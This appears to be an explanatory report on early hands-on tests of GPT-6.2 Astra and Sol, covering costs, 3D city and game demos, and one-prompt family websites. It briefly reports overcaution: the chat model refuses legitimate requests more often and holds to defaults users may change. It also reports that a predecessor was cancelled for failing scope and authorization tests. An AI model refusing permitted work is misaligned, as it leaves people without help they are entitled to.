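# Hands-on tests of GPT-6.2 by developers and tech journalists, November 2026

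## What GPT-6.2 is and who tried it first

GPT-6.2 is a pair of large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write text and computer code on request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released both on 17 November 2026. The larger and more expensive model is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the model "for your hardest projects". GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much for the same amount of text, and OpenAI offers it for everyday work. Within hours, developers and journalists were giving the models practical jobs and publishing the results. Most of these were hands-on tests, informal trials in which a person sets a real job, usually once, and judges the result without a fixed scoring rule.

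A trial starts with a prompt, the instruction that the user types. In an ordinary chat, the model answers and stops. GPT-6.2 can also work as an agent, running in a loop in which it picks a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a code runner, reads the result and picks the next step, until it marks the job as finished. An agent can hand parts of a job to subagents, other copies of the model. In agentic coding, the model writes code, runs it, finds errors and corrects them with little help.

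The two models have different predecessors. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). GPT-6.1 Sol followed at the company's developer conference later that month. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in internal tests of whether it stayed within its scope and authorization. So people who upgraded to the new Astra were mostly comparing it with GPT-6 Astra, while users of the new Sol could compare it with the more recent GPT-6.1 Sol.

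### Where the models run and who can use them

At launch, subscribers could use GPT-6.2 through two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Work and Codex. ChatGPT Work is the part of ChatGPT that takes on whole jobs. Since August it has also been able to work on some websites that require a login, so a user can "hand off a task and step away", in the words of OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Codex is a coding tool that programmers run from a command line or as a desktop app. Developers can also send requests to the model from their own software through the API (application programming interface), and they pay by the amount of text. Amazon and Microsoft resell GPT-6.2 Astra on their cloud services at OpenAI's price, or for 10% more if the customer wants the work kept in one region, according to ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

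Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans got both models in Work and Codex. Ultrafast, a faster and more expensive service, was available with only Sol on the $200 Pro plan and with either model on the $500 plan.

OpenAI did not begin rolling out GPT-6.2 to the ordinary chat window until Monday 23 November, when it released a version of Sol tuned for conversation, as Schock (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT*. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers received it. Users of the Free and Go plans did not, and OpenAI gave them no date. The name "GPT-6.2" is therefore ambiguous. Someone who tried it in ChatGPT Work on 18 November may have used Astra as an agent, while someone who asked a question in the chat window a week later was using the conversational version of Sol, so little can be inferred about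 one from a trial of the other.

Astra accepts text and images but produces only text, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). It does not handle audio or video. When a tester asks for a website or a 3D city, Astra writes a program, which the tester's browser runs to display the result. TrustList also lists the length limits, which OpenAI measures in tokens. A token, often part of a word, is the unit in which models process text and usage is billed. One request can hold 1,050,000 tokens in total, with up to 922,000 for the input and up to 128,000 for the answer. At the usual rule of thumb of three words to four tokens, the input alone could run to nearly 700,000 English words. The model's training data end at 18 May 2026, so for anything later it depends on what the user supplies or what it finds on the web.

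### What a job costs

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists the new models' prices, and Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) compares them with those of the older models.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
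| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |

Suppose a developer sends Astra 50,000 tokens of existing code and gets 20,000 tokens back. The input costs 40 cents (0.05 million × $8) and the output costs 80 cents (0.02 million × $40), so the total is $1.20. With the same token counts, Sol would cost 30 cents. The output count includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer, so even a short answer can be expensive.

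Agents use more input because the model has to take in the earlier material again at every step of the loop. Twenty further steps over the same 50,000 tokens add up to a million tokens of input, or $8 at the full rate. If OpenAI keeps that material in a cache, a temporary store, the twenty readings cost 40 cents, plus 50 cents for half an hour of storage. Willison calls the lower cache price "great news" for long agentic sessions. TrustList reports that once the input passes 272,000 tokens, OpenAI charges double for all of the input and one and a half times the normal rate for the output. Subscribers instead pay a flat fee for a usage allowance, which a wasteful job uses up faster.

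How many tokens a job takes depends heavily on the effort level, a setting that governs how much work the model puts into a request. Willison, an independent software developer and blogger, used three of the levels (high, xhigh and max) through the API, and a further one, ultra, in Codex. He asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and this time he published the cost of each drawing, here in cents:

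| Model | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 11.55 | 17.70 | 88.71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.37 | 33.85 | 63.21 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.41 | 6.74 | 13.69 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.66 | 5.39 | 13.48 |

The same request to the same model cost nearly eight times as much at max effort as at high, so a report of a hands-on test that omits the effort level is missing a good part of how the tester ran the model.

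The drawings also allow a rough check of OpenAI's claim that both models do better work with fewer output tokens. Because the request is very short, nearly all of the cost is for output, so dividing each drawing's cost by the output price gives an approximate token count. At high, the new Astra used about 2,900 tokens, compared with 3,700 for GPT-6 Astra. At xhigh, it used 4,400, compared with 6,800. At max, the count rose from about 12,600 to 22,000, and the drawing cost 40% more despite the lower price. Sol used a third fewer tokens than its predecessor at high, a quarter more at xhigh and about the same number at max. One drawing per setting is thin evidence, and a drawing is not the kind of demanding task OpenAI had in mind, but the results suggest that the saving depends on the setting and that users may not see it at max.

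### What OpenAI said users would notice

People can check many of OpenAI's claims by looking at what the model produces. Newsroom America reports that the company said Astra writes cleaner code and better frontends (the parts of a site or program that people see and click) for websites, games and 3D design. OpenAI also said that the model's slides, spreadsheets and documents follow templates and professional conventions more closely. Riley says more specifically that Astra can match a slide template from the original file or a screenshot, down to the exact font size, which anyone with an old slide deck can test in a few minutes.

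Another claim was that GPT-6.2 is better at computer use, which means operating a browser or other software by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Expectations were already high, because in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had described the older model as the best in the world at this. Its examples were filling in online forms, organizing a calendar and testing the features of a website the model had just built.

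The claims about pictures and instructions are most explicit for the chat version of Sol. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, lists gains in image understanding, web research and instruction following, which means doing what the user asked within the user's limits, even when those limits change along the way. Schock, who summarizes the system card (the document in which OpenAI describes a model's tests and risks), adds that the model is better at picking out small details in images. The system card also reports two drawbacks that seem at odds with the claim about instructions, and a tester could easily encounter them alongside the improvements. The chat model refuses legitimate requests slightly more often, and it keeps more closely to OpenAI's default behavior even where users are entitled to change it.

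Two benchmark results help explain people's hopes for the release. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in many steps, OpenAI reported that the new Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost. The 20% price cut explains only part of that saving. The rest has to come from fewer tokens and the cheaper cache, so users had reason to expect long jobs to use less of their allowance. Companies with early access reported similar improvements. The accounting start-up Basis, for example, said that its average time for long accounting jobs had fallen by half. On FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's coding test, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. If that carried over to ordinary projects, most people would have little reason to pay for Astra.

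OpenAI rates both models as Critical for cybersecurity, a risk threshold in its own safety rules, and launched them with tighter safeguards that also block some legitimate security research. A refusal to do such research reflects company policy and is weak evidence of what the model can do.

### The people who tried it

OpenAI let some developers, writers and companies use the models before the release. These early-access testers had the most time, enough to leave coding projects running for days. One of them, the developer Theo Browne, sent OpenAI a feedback letter before the release and later published it as a review. The testers praised Astra's 3D work and its ability to spot problems that other models had missed, but complained about jobs that went in circles or stopped too soon. Keverenge reports that Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in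 the last three to four days before launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed them. Sottiaux has an obvious interest in saying so, though he also conceded that creative taste and ease of use still needed work. Nobody outside the company can tell which complaints the late changes dealt with unless the same jobs are repeated on the released models.

Journalists at consumer technology sites approached GPT-6.2 as ordinary subscribers. Future publishes both of the sites that matter most here, TechRadar and Tom's Guide. The sites' articles appeared within a day of the launch, when anyone on an eligible paid plan could use the same models, and featured tasks that a general reader could picture. Not all of the journalists ran their own tests. Barlow (2026), in *OpenAI just launched GPT-6.2, and it's come a long way*, described a virtual Paris that a developer had made, while Caswell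 (2026), in *I tested ChatGPT’s new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, built a website to keep a family organized.

Independent bloggers had less reach but often showed more of their work. Willison ran his trials through the API and Codex, which any paying developer could also use, and published his prompts, results and costs. He also gives each new model the same tasks, so readers can compare this month's pelican drawing with September's, which most hands-on tests don't allow.

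The main events of the first days ran as follows:

- **17 November:** OpenAI releases both models. The same evening Barlow reports on the virtual Paris, and Willison posts his drawings and price comparison along with an extract from Browne's letter.
- **18 November:** Caswell publishes the account of the family website, which took about 15 minutes to build. Keverenge reports the early testers' complaints and OpenAI's reply.
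- **23 November:** The chat version of Sol starts to reach paying subscribers.
- **24 November:** Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that OpenAI will withdraw an older model popular for chatting, and that its fans consider GPT-6.2 an inferior replacement.
- **25 November:** Caswell suggests five things to try with the new version in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major GPT-6.2 upgrade*.

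## Building Paris and other 3D worlds in a browser

On the evening of the release, TechRadar ran a picture captioned "Paris Atlas, created by ChatGPT-6.2". According to Barlow's headline, one developer had used the new model "to recreate the whole of Paris as an explorable virtual world", which opens in a web browser. The headline and caption don't include the developer's name, the prompt, the source of the map data, the working time, what the developer fixed by hand, or whether the model was Astra or Sol.

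These gaps limit what readers can conclude from the picture. The developer might have typed one sentence and got back a finished city, spent days correcting streets, or only asked the model to improve a working map viewer, and each would be very different evidence of what the model can do. The credit is also ambiguous, because the caption names GPT-6.2 as the city's maker while the headline names a developer who used it.

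Reproducing the whole of Paris may be the easiest part of the claim, though it sounds the most impressive. The city proper covers about 105 square kilometers and has roughly 100,000 buildings, but volunteers have already mapped their outlines, so neither a person nor a model has to design them one by one.

### How a browser city is usually built

The general method, which Paris Atlas may or may not have used, starts with OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that volunteers maintain. The map stores a building as a list of corner points, each with a latitude and longitude, along with labels such as the number of floors. A program can download all the buildings in a chosen area through Overpass, a public service for extracting OpenStreetMap data.

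The previous Astra could already handle this step without help. In *Generating running routes with GPT-6 Astra and ChatGPT Work*, Willison (2026) describes asking it for 5 km and 10 km runs that start and finish at his house. The model used Nominatim to convert the address to coordinates, fetched the local roads and trails from Overpass and calculated the loops. This took 27 minutes at max effort, and the shorter route was 5.1 km. Willison could not see the code the model had run, and he learned which services it had used only by asking. A developer who generates a city this way may also know little about what went into it.

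Latitude and longitude are angles, so the program next has to turn them into meters. A thousandth of a degree of latitude is about 111 m everywhere. Lines of longitude get closer together toward the poles, so the program multiplies 111 m by the cosine of the latitude to get the length of a thousandth of a degree of longitude. For Paris, at about 48.86 degrees north, that is 111 × 0.658, or about 73 m. The program then picks a starting point and measures every corner from there.

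Take an invented building in central Paris, with the starting point at longitude 2.3500 and latitude 48.8560:

| Corner | Longitude | Latitude | Meters east | Meters north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 2.3520 | 48.8570 | 146.0 | 111.0 |
| Southeast | 2.3523 | 48.8570 | 167.9 | 111.0 |
| Northeast | 2.3523 | 48.8572 | 167.9 | 133.2 |
| Northwest | 2.3520 | 48.8572 | 146.0 | 133.2 |

The building measures 0.0003 by 0.0002 degrees, which makes it look 1.5 times as wide as it is deep, but in meters it is almost square, at 21.9 by 22.2. A program that leaves out the cosine makes it 33 m wide and stretches the whole city by half from east to west. A subtler version of this mistake involves Web Mercator, the projection most online maps use, which enlarges both directions by a factor of about 1.5 at the latitude of Paris. The streets keep their shape, but if the program leaves the heights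 in true meters, every building looks a third too low.

The height comes from the labels. If the map gives six floors but no height in meters, the program can assume 3 m per floor and make the building 18 m tall. It copies the four corners 18 m up and joins the two sets with walls and a flat roof, which programmers call extrusion. Graphics chips draw triangles, so the four walls take two each and the roof takes two more, for a total of ten. An outline with n corners takes 3n − 2 triangles if it has no courtyard. Many Paris buildings have courtyards, which the map records as a second outline inside the first, and a program that ignores the second outline will roof them over.

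To display all this, the model usually writes code for three.js, a free library that lets a web page draw 3D scenes with the computer's graphics chip. The code sets up the lights and a camera that follows the visitor, and the browser can redraw the scene 60 or more times a second. If the average building has twelve corners, 100,000 buildings contain 3.4 million triangles. A good graphics chip can handle that many, but processing 100,000 separate objects in every frame slows the browser down, so the program merges neighboring buildings into larger pieces.

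The program also avoids loading the whole city at once by fetching new squares of the map as the visitor moves and dropping those left behind. If the squares are 250 m across, Paris has about 1,700 of them, and a circle of 1 km radius around the visitor covers the area of only 50. Fog or simplified shapes can hide the places where the detail stops.

A developer can also skip most of these steps. Google, for example, sells access to ready-made 3D models of cities that it builds from aerial photographs. A Paris based on those would look far more realistic than one made of extruded outlines, but GPT-6.2 would have written little more than the viewer. The source of the data therefore matters more for judging Paris Atlas than how good the picture looks. Anyone with a working link to such a page can check the source in the browser's developer tools, which list the servers the page loads its data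 from.

### Willison's walking city

Willison set a similar task. His one-sentence prompt asked for a three.js animation in which Yonkers, a city just north of New York City, "stands up as a big mech (cool stand up motion)" and then stomps around Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn. It also asked the model to use OpenStreetMap data. A mech is a giant walking robot, as seen in Japanese cartoons and video games.

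He ran the prompt on both GPT-6.2 models in the command-line version of Codex, at ultra effort. Each produced an animation that plays in a browser. He thought neither turned Yonkers into a robot well enough, at least compared with the versions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. He did not rank the more expensive Astra above Sol.

His complaint is a narrow one. He found no fault with the map or the buildings, the parts of the job for which a standard recipe exists. He objected to the transformation, which the prompt left almost entirely to the model. One simple way to program it is to give each building two positions, one on the map and one on the robot's body, and to move it from the first to the second as a number t goes from 0 to 1:

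position = (1 − t) × place on the map + t × place on the body

This gets every building to the right place, but the city looks like a cloud of flying blocks along the way. The robot only looks like it is standing up if its limbs hold together, its legs push against the ground and its body shifts its weight. A "cool stand up motion" also has no standard definition, and the model has to review its own animation critically to notice that the motion is dull.

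Willison then gave Astra a task with much firmer requirements, almost all of them measurable. Again at ultra effort, but this time in the Codex desktop app, he asked for a video of the two animations playing one above the other, with a label on each half. It had to be square, 2,000 pixels on each side, and 10 seconds long, though he later changed the length to 20 seconds. Astra produced a video that he published with his review.

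Willison judged only one animation from each model, and he had ordered them himself, but he posted all four so that readers can compare them. His preference also fits what two other testers had found with the older GPT-6 Astra. In *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer (2026) made that model his default for almost everything but still used Claude for design and "certain 3D tasks". In October, Migdał's *I gave Opus 5.5 one prompt and six hours* (2026) compared it with Claude Opus 5.5 on a three.js version of *Invisible Cities*, Italo Calvino's novel about imaginary cities. Migdał called GPT-6 Astra a jump for puzzles and Opus 5.5 a jump for design. All three testers knew which model had made what, a weakness that blind votes avoid, but their preferences agreed even though they set different tasks.

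### Games and scenes from short prompts

Zhang (2026), a reviewer in China, was more impressed. *深度实测 GPT-6.2* (roughly, "GPT-6.2 tested in depth"), published on the technology site ifanr the day after the release, covers a series of 3D jobs. The first was a first-person shooter. The prompt asked for photorealistic graphics to rival a big-budget game, but allowed the game to be as small as a single level. Astra finished it in 17 minutes, even at ultra effort.

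Zhang found an animated peacock the most convincing. The prompt was a one-line request for an extremely realistic, interactive 3D animation of the bird spreading its tail. Astra returned a scene that opens directly and lets the user turn the view and manually move the tail from folded to fully open. The eyespots on individual feathers are visible close up.

In another test, GPT-6.2 copied a well-known demonstration of Claude Fable 5.2, a pop-up book that the player can walk into. A paper traveler with a lantern follows a stream past a red bridge and a mountain village. Trees and houses rise from the page ahead of the traveler and fold flat again behind. A browser city also loads and removes streets as the player moves, but its developer tries to keep the player from noticing.

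The notes that Astra delivered with the book puzzled Zhang, who thought that someone who just wanted a small demo would not understand them. According to one note, Astra's test environment could only draw with SwiftShader, which does the work of a graphics chip on the computer's main processor, usually much more slowly. Astra could therefore check that the book opened and the trees stood up, but it could not directly measure how smoothly the scene would run on the user's machine. According to another note, an attempt to publish an online preview had failed because of a fault in DNS, the system that translates web addresses. A plainer note would have helped the user, such as "I couldn't test the speed, and the online preview didn't work."

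Astra also built an open-world crime game set in a sunny city modeled on 1980s Miami. Zhang got a playable game and a report on how the model had tested it, with scenes of fighting, driving a sports car, braking and walking on the beach. Users can see from such a report what the model tried, but they still need someone else to play the game, because a new player will soon try things the model may not have tested, such as driving into the sea or climbing a fence.

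Zhang's article describes no failed 3D attempts and doesn't compare Astra with a rival on the same prompt. Its good results are therefore compatible with Willison's preference for Claude and Gemini, since Astra can be very good at 3D objects and familiar kinds of game but still do worse than its rivals on an unusual animation. Zhang also reports that the harshest critics on X, where Shumer had called the new model practically unusable, still conceded its strength in 3D modeling and spatial reasoning. Their praise deserves some weight because they were otherwise so annoyed with the model.

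### The September demos and Kotaku's objection

People were making worlds like these before GPT-6.2. *Introducing GPT-6 Astra for developers* (Willison, 2026) quotes a video for the September release, in which the speaker said that GPT-6 Astra "excels at building 3D models" and listed gardens, shipyards, animals and cityscapes among the examples. OpenAI's *Building games with Astra* describes a space exploration game made in Codex, from the first concept art to planets the player can land on. The game is procedural, meaning that it generates its planets from rules. It is easier to judge kindly than a virtual Paris, which people can compare with the real city.

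Professional developers also used the older model. Playco, a game company, connected it to the game-building programs Unity and Godot so that it could edit a scene, play the game and look for bugs. In OpenAI's *Playco cut manual fixes 50% prototyping games with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Playco reports making three themed prototypes from one "grey box", a plain test level without artwork. It says that most worked on the first take and that it needed half as many manual fixes as with the previous model. These results come from a customer story on the website of OpenAI, which sells the model.

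*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Lets People Remake Existing Games, But Worse* (Haddick, 2026), published on the games site Kotaku, sharply criticized several hobby projects that had spread on social media. One user had made imitations of *Super Smash Bros.*, *Mario Kart* and a few other games for about $10 of computing each. Haddick pointed out that the *Smash Bros.* copy lacked the physics, the animations, the full set of game modes and any stage beyond the first. In a copy of *Contra*, the jumps looked floaty and enemy fire seemed to do the heroes no harm. In a version of *The Simpsons: Hit and Run*, the car didn't move correctly and there were no characters.

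Another user built a simple *Sonic the Hedgehog* game at two effort levels. Max took 53 minutes and used 4% of the user's weekly allowance, while medium took 25 minutes and used 1%. Haddick found that a *Sonic* imitation lacked color, proportion and any sense of speed.

Haddick complained that the copies were worse than the originals, that they contained no original ideas, and that their makers used other people's characters. The first complaint is hard to dispute, although a studio's finished game is a high standard for something that cost $10. Copying a known game does make faults easier to spot. Anyone who has played *Sonic* can tell within seconds that the speed is wrong, but they might miss the same fault in a new game. The people who asked for copies are mainly responsible for the lack of originality, but it also weakens the demos as evidence, because human designers had already worked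 out the rules, levels and look of those games and the model had much less to decide. The same applies to ifanr's crime game, whose setting closely resembles *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*.

The demos also came from people inclined to like the model. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) noted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that enthusiasts, but not skeptics, had been given an early look at it, and that few people in either group post their failures.

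Two projects by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, answer Haddick better. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) had GPT-6 Astra turn *Zork*, a 1977 text adventure, into a 3D action game. *Zork* was also an existing game, but it had no pictures to copy, so the model had to decide what the white house looks like and how to turn the words "fight the troll" into an action scene. It also had to design the grue, a monster that eats people in the dark and is otherwise barely described in the original.

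The other project was a 3D reconstruction of the writer Umberto Eco's library in Milan, which Mollick gave to Claude Fable 5.1. The model could not find a floor plan, so it worked from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogs. It placed about 5,000 identified books among 27,000 shelf slots, marked every book as certain, a guess or unknown, and put fog over the bookcases that no camera had reached. A virtual Paris could mark its guesses too. If the map lacked a building's height and the program assumed six floors, it could show that building in a different color so that visitors could tell what was measured from what was invented.

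### How to check a 3D world

Checking the distances between landmarks first can expose a mistake that affects the entire map. The Arc de Triomphe and Notre-Dame are about 0.0549 degrees of longitude and 0.0208 degrees of latitude apart, or 4.0 km east to west and 2.3 km north to south. The straight-line distance is 4.6 km. If the virtual distance is 6.5 km, the program probably didn't multiply longitude by the cosine of the latitude. A mirrored map is just as easy to catch, because a visitor who stands on a bridge and faces downstream should have the Left Bank on the left.

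Montmartre rises roughly 100 m above the Seine, but building outlines contain no information about hills, so a city made only from them stands on flat ground. Landmarks can be misleading because developers tend to give them special treatment. Extruding the outline of the Eiffel Tower would produce a solid block about 125 m wide and 330 m tall, so any recognizable tower must have come from another source. An ordinary street corner is a better test of the rest of the city. A visitor can compare its number of floors, street width and roof shapes with a street-level photograph of the same spot.

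The next test is whether visitors can walk through solid objects. Besides drawing a wall, the program needs a separate collision rule to stop people from passing through it. A good test covers corners, courtyards, stairs and the undersides of bridges, all at speed. Many simple programs check the visitor's position only once per frame. Someone flying at 50 m per second moves 0.8 m between frames when the browser draws 60 a second, but 5 m when it draws only 10, which is enough to skip past a wall without touching it. A world that passes this test on a fast computer can therefore fail it on a slow one.

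The frame rate should be measured separately, on a named computer and in a busy part of the city. At 60 frames per second, the browser has 16.7 milliseconds to draw each frame. If the picture freezes for half a second while new streets load, then runs at full speed for the next half second, the average is still about 30 frames per second, the same as for a world that runs steadily at 30. The longest pause is therefore more useful than the average, and the visitor should look for it while moving fast, when the program has the most to load. Based on Astra's note about SwiftShader, the model may never have tested its work on a graphics chip.

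Finally, the visitor should leave the route shown in the video. A developer who records a walk past the Louvre may have checked only that walk. Paris has 20 districts, so one randomly chosen spot in each makes a reasonable tour. Even if all 20 look right, about one place in seven could still be broken, since 20 random spots would miss faults that common about 5% of the time. It also helps to turn around, because the program may have removed the street behind the visitor, and to come back later to see whether the same buildings are still there. A careful developer will have put a barrier or a message at the edge of the map so that visitors don't walk off the last street and fall.

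## Building a website from one prompt

Caswell gave GPT-6.2 Astra a single prompt for a family organization website and had the result in about 15 minutes. The project is less ambitious than a virtual Paris, but far more people have a use for a family website.

Caswell's verdict, a website "I'd actually use", is a prediction, because her article came out the morning after the release. A family needs a few weeks to find out whether everyone keeps adding appointments or goes back to the paper calendar on the fridge. But Caswell has three children, so she was better placed than most testers to judge whether the site had the right things on it.

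She had also built a site this way before GPT-6.2 existed. Tom's Guide's *I built a website without leaving ChatGPT* describes how she uploaded four book reviews as Word documents and typed, "Make me a website about the books I've read this month." ChatGPT chose the layout, and she reported that the site was live in under five minutes. She wanted it to feel like a reading journal and could steer it that way with further requests in plain English. The book site mostly had to display text she had already written. A family organizer is harder to build, and much harder to judge from a screenshot, because it usually has to accept and save new entries from several people.

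### From a vague wish to a working page

A parent might type only "Make a website to keep our family organized." The prompt doesn't specify any features, so the model has to choose them, perhaps a shared calendar, a chore chart and a shopping list. It also has to decide the details of each feature. For the calendar, these include which day starts the week, how to handle repeating events and who may delete an entry.

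Puter's *Ship a Full-Stack App with One Prompt* reports that OpenAI promised the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, would fill routine gaps in a prompt from context and ask a question when the answer could change the outcome. By that standard, the model can pick the colors itself, but it should ask whether the grandparents will use the site, because the answer affects how people sign in.

Some users of the new Astra doubt that it guesses their intentions well. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

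The Chinese reviewer 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *深度实测GPT-6.2 Astra，OpenAI在偏科的道路上越走越远了* (roughly, "GPT-6.2 Astra tested in depth: OpenAI grows ever more lopsided"), asked how to add a comment section to AIHOT, a news site that the reviewer runs alone. The prompt asked for the cheapest design that was safe and legal. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took about five minutes and suggested reusing the site's existing automatic review system for news. Astra took 24 minutes and recommended that a person check the comments at first, which is normal for a company with staff but a poor fit for a hobby project. The reviewer was appalled at the idea of sitting in front of a screen all day to approve comments.

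Once the model has its list, it writes the code, which for a shared calendar has three parts. A page in each visitor's browser displays the calendar and its buttons, a program on a server accepts or rejects new entries, and a database stores the accepted ones. The model can then test the page in a browser and repair what fails, but it is checking the site against its own list. If the list omits repeating events, the model is unlikely to notice that they are missing.

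### How ChatGPT hosts the site

ChatGPT's Sites feature writes a website and also puts it online, a step that chatbots long left to the user. It opened as a public beta on 9 July, according to Playcode's *ChatGPT Sites explained* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, the user describes the site, looks at a private preview, asks for changes and then deploys it to a web address. At first only the owner can open it, along with the administrators if it belongs to a company's workspace. The owner can then invite particular people or make the site public.

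Plus and Pro subscriptions currently include hosting, while building and editing use the same allowance as Codex. Each site's database can hold up to 10 GB, enough for 20 million family calendar entries at 500 bytes each.

ChatGPT can also make small tools without publishing a website. On 7 November, before GPT-6.2 came out, TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now build custom apps for you in seconds* described six attempts to build apps with GPT-6, on subjects from holiday planning to moral dilemmas. The apps used Intelligent UI, a feature that puts buttons, charts and sliders into the conversation. That suits a calculator for one person, but a family organizer also needs an address that everyone can open and entries that they all share.

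### What a single prompt leaves untested

A one-prompt test is a good way to find out whether the model guesses sensibly and delivers a finished site. But the vaguer the prompt, the harder it is to fail. A tester who asks for "a family website" may be pleased with many different designs, and there are plenty of existing family organizers for the model to imitate.

Someone who knows exactly what they want is much harder to satisfy. Grush (2026, *Every household management app I tried came up short*) tried several apps, including Cozi and Sweepy, and found that each lacked something. He then built his own with Claude, starting from a spreadsheet of the features he wanted. Sharing data between devices was one of the hardest parts. At first he exported and imported files, and he stuck an old tablet to the fridge as a family hub. Within about a month the app tracked spending, supplies and cleaning,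 and he later began experimenting with an online database. After months of new versions, he used the app nearly every day but still considered it unfinished. Sites would have spared him some of the technical work, but he would still have needed time to find out what his family wanted.

Some omissions in a new site can't be spotted from its looks. TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Sites* used ChatGPT to turn a project spreadsheet into a dashboard, which was much more presentable than the original. ChatGPT told the testers that the page was static and wouldn't follow changes in the spreadsheet only when they asked about updates. They then asked it to check the spreadsheet once an hour.

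Security flaws are even harder to see. The page might hide the "delete" button from the children while the server still accepts a delete request from anyone. The site would look right in every screenshot, but a teenager who sent that request could empty the calendar. OpenAI's *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites* makes the owner responsible for the site and its content. OpenAI also bars sites from handling protected health information or targeting children under 13, so a chore page for an eight-year-old may not be allowed.

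A one-prompt test also doesn't cover maintenance. If an update goes wrong, the owner can restore an earlier version of the code, but this doesn't restore the database. If the update deleted the family's birthdays, they will still be missing, so it is worth saving a copy of the entries before updating. One person may also have to do all the maintenance, because only members of the owner's ChatGPT workspace can get editing rights, and a couple with two personal accounts don't share a workspace.

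### A checklist for a family site

Fifteen minutes of building deserves at least as much checking. These questions cover the faults that would annoy a family most:

- Does a new entry survive a reload?
- Do two people see the same calendar, even after both have changed it?
- Are the times still right when someone travels or the clocks change?
- Who can open the page, and who can delete things?
- Can people read it and add to it on a phone?

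Take an imaginary site with a shared calendar, on which a parent in New York enters "Swimming, Tuesday, 4 p.m." OpenAI recommends submitting a sample entry, reloading the page and then looking at it from a second account. Both steps are necessary, because the site could be keeping the entry in any of three places:

| Where the entry is | After a reload | On the other parent's phone |
|---|---|---|
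| The open page's memory | Gone | Missing |
| The first parent's browser storage | Still there | Missing |
| A shared database | Still there | Visible |

A parent who only reloads the page can't tell the second case from the third. The second would work well enough for a private diary but not for a family calendar.

Next, both parents open the swimming entry at the same time. One changes the time from 4:00 to 4:30 and saves. The other, whose phone still shows 4:00, adds "bring goggles" and then saves. If the site stores each phone's whole copy of the entry, the second save changes the time back to 4:00, and somebody arrives half an hour early. A better site saves only the part that changed, or warns the second parent that their copy is out of date.

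Time zones cause mistakes that are harder to notice. Many programs store times in UTC, the world's reference time, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter, so a 4 p.m. swimming lesson is stored as 21:00 UTC. If the site repeats the lesson every week at 21:00 UTC, it will move to 5 p.m. in New York when the clocks go forward in March. Birthdays can also appear a day early. If the site stores 5 January as midnight UTC, a browser in New York may show it as 7 p.m. on 4 January. The parent can test for both mistakes by adding a birthday and a weekly lesson that runs into April.

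To check who can open the page, the parent should copy its address into a private browser window, where nobody is signed in. If the site is private, the calendar shouldn't appear. An invited relative has to sign in with the ChatGPT account that received the invitation, so a grandmother without an account can't get in unless she creates one or the owner makes the site public. Making it public would let strangers see where a child is every Tuesday at four, unless the site has a working sign-in of its own. The parent should then try to delete the swimming lesson while signed in to an account that shouldn't be able to delete it.

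Testing the site on a phone takes a minute. A typical phone screen is about 390 pixels wide as web designers count them, so a month view with seven columns leaves about 55 pixels for each day. "Swimming 4 p.m." needs roughly 100 pixels in ordinary small type. The site has to cut the text off, shrink it until it is unreadable, or switch to a list of days, which is usually the best choice. The parent should also add an entry on the phone, because the on-screen keyboard can cover the "save" button.

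### How good the pages look

Testers disagree more about Astra's taste in design. Zhang asked it for the most beautiful and stunning web page it could imagine, in a single HTML file. Astra made an atlas of imaginary deep-sea life that works offline. Rose-gold jellyfish pulse in dark water, and the reader can move a magnifying glass over the specimens or open a field notebook of pencil drawings. An optional underwater soundtrack changes with each plate. Zhang also liked an interactive news timeline and the slides that Astra made from it, and thought that leading models had mostly lost the "AI flavor" that everything they made used to have.

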